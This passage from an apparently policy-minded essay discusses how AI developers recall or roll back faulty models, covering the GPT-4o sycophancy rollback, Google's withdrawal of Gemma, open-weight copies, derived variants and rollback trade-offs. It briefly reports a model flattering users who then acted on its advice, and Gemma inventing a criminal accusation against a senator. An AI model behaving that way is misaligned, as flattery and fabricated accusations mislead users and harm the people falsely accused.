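The rollback also removed whatever was good in the update, since OpenAI had merged all the changes into one model. It could not undo what people had already done on the model's advice. It worked quickly only because so many users noticed the fault within two days. The update had done well in OpenAI's automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it before release had liked it. Some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway. A fault that appears only in rare conversations could go unnoticed for months, and by then the last good version would be far out of date.

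### Gemma and the copies outside Google's control

Google's withdrawal of Gemma had a much smaller effect. Gemma is a family of open-weight models that people could try in AI Studio, a Google website for developers. At the end of October 2025, a US senator complained that Gemma had invented a criminal accusation against her. Within days, Google removed Gemma from AI Studio, saying it had intended the model for developers, not for answering factual questions.

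Google closed one way of reaching the model. It did not restore an earlier version, so it did not need to have kept one. Developers could still use Gemma through Google's programming interface, and anyone could still download the weights. Google had announced in May 2025 that people had downloaded Gemma models more than 150 million times and published over 70,000 variants. Many of those downloads must have been repeats or abandoned experiments, but nobody could say how many working copies there were.

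The withdrawal made the false accusation less likely to reach people who might believe it, since casual users tend to try a model on a website and rarely run it on their own computers. Reaching fewer casual users may be most of what a recall could achieve against a false statement about one person, but it would achieve almost nothing against dangerous knowledge, because someone who wants to build a weapon will take the trouble to download a copy.

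A developer can delete the weights from its own page and ask sites such as Hugging Face to delete their copies. The sites could compare uploaded files with a digital fingerprint of the recalled weights, but this would catch only exact copies. A licence may require users to delete the model, but the developer can enforce this only against users it can find. The practical time to prevent harm from open weights is therefore before they are published.

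### Models built from the faulty one

Many of Gemma's variants are fine-tuned models, which other people trained further for their own purposes. If the original memorised a woman's home address, a variant that answers questions about cooking may still be able to produce it. Correcting the original does not correct the variants, and their makers would have to start again from the corrected weights.

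The Commission's 2025 guidelines generally treat someone who modifies a general-purpose model as the provider of a new one only if the modification used more than a third of the original's training compute. Few fine-tuners use close to that much. Article 93 is addressed to providers, so the Commission's request would go to the original developer, which has no control over the variants. National authorities can act against products that use the variants, but only one product at a time.

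Distilled models are harder still to trace. In distillation, a developer trains a new model to imitate the answers of an existing one. The new model has different weights and may have a different design, so comparing the files would not connect the two. It may still have copied the fault, particularly if the fault is a habit that appears in many answers, such as flattery. A single fact, such as an address, is less likely to be copied unless the original model gave it in an answer used for the training. Someone can also distil a model through an ordinary paid account without the original developer's knowledge.

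US deletion orders have dealt with derived models by requiring the company to destroy everything it developed from unlawfully collected data. This covers variants the company holds, but not copies of the original model that hobbyists or foreign firms have already downloaded.

### Customers who depend on one version

A successful recall can harm some of the developer's customers. Businesses often build on a fixed version of a model so that its behaviour does not change. Suppose a bank has spent three months testing one version before letting it answer customers' questions about mortgages. If the developer withdraws that version overnight, the bank must either switch off its service or use a replacement it has not tested. The replacement could introduce errors that are worse for the bank's customers than the original fault.

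Cornelißen advises companies to design their software so that they can change models in the settings, and to rehearse a switch to a second supplier or a model they run themselves. This is sensible, but it deals only with the technical side of the change, and the bank would still have to repeat its tests.

An authority could match the deadline for withdrawing a model to the danger it poses. A model that helps novices make weapons should be withdrawn at once, whatever the disruption. If a model gives wrong dates of birth, the developer could offer the corrected version alongside the old one for a few months, with a filter on both. Letting customers keep the old version indefinitely would repeat the weakness in Tesla's remedy, which relied partly on owners to opt in.

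### When a rollback is the right remedy

In a rollback, the developer restores an earlier version whose behaviour is already known, instead of repairing the faulty model (correction) or training a new one (retraining). This makes it the fastest complete remedy for a fault that a recent update introduced, and the developer can use it before anyone has found the cause.

Rolling back to an earlier version does little for faults that the earlier version shares. Updates like those to GPT-4o usually change only the later stages of training, so if the pretrained base memorised the woman's address, the developer would have to return to an older base without it, if one exists. Rollback also does little for the schoolteacher, since an older version may invent things about him too. It can help with dangerous knowledge if the earlier version was noticeably less capable. Anthropic relied on roughly this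 when it passed blocked requests to an older model.

Restoring an earlier version of a model can also undo corrections. Suppose a developer removes an address from the model by unlearning in March, releases a faulty update in May and returns to the February version, whose weights still contain the address. A filter would have stayed in place because it is separate from the model, which is one practical advantage of filters over changes to the weights. After any rollback, the developer should repeat its tests for every correction made since the restored version.

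The need to keep old versions as a fallback also conflicts with the need to delete them. A developer that retrains a model without someone's data has not fully removed that data while the earlier model remains ready for use. But if it deletes the earlier model on the day the new one is released, it has no fallback. An authority could let the developer keep the old weights under restricted access for a fixed period, such as 60 days, and use them only in an emergency and with the filter still running. Once the new model has proved stable, the developer would delete the old one and keep the new one as its fallback.
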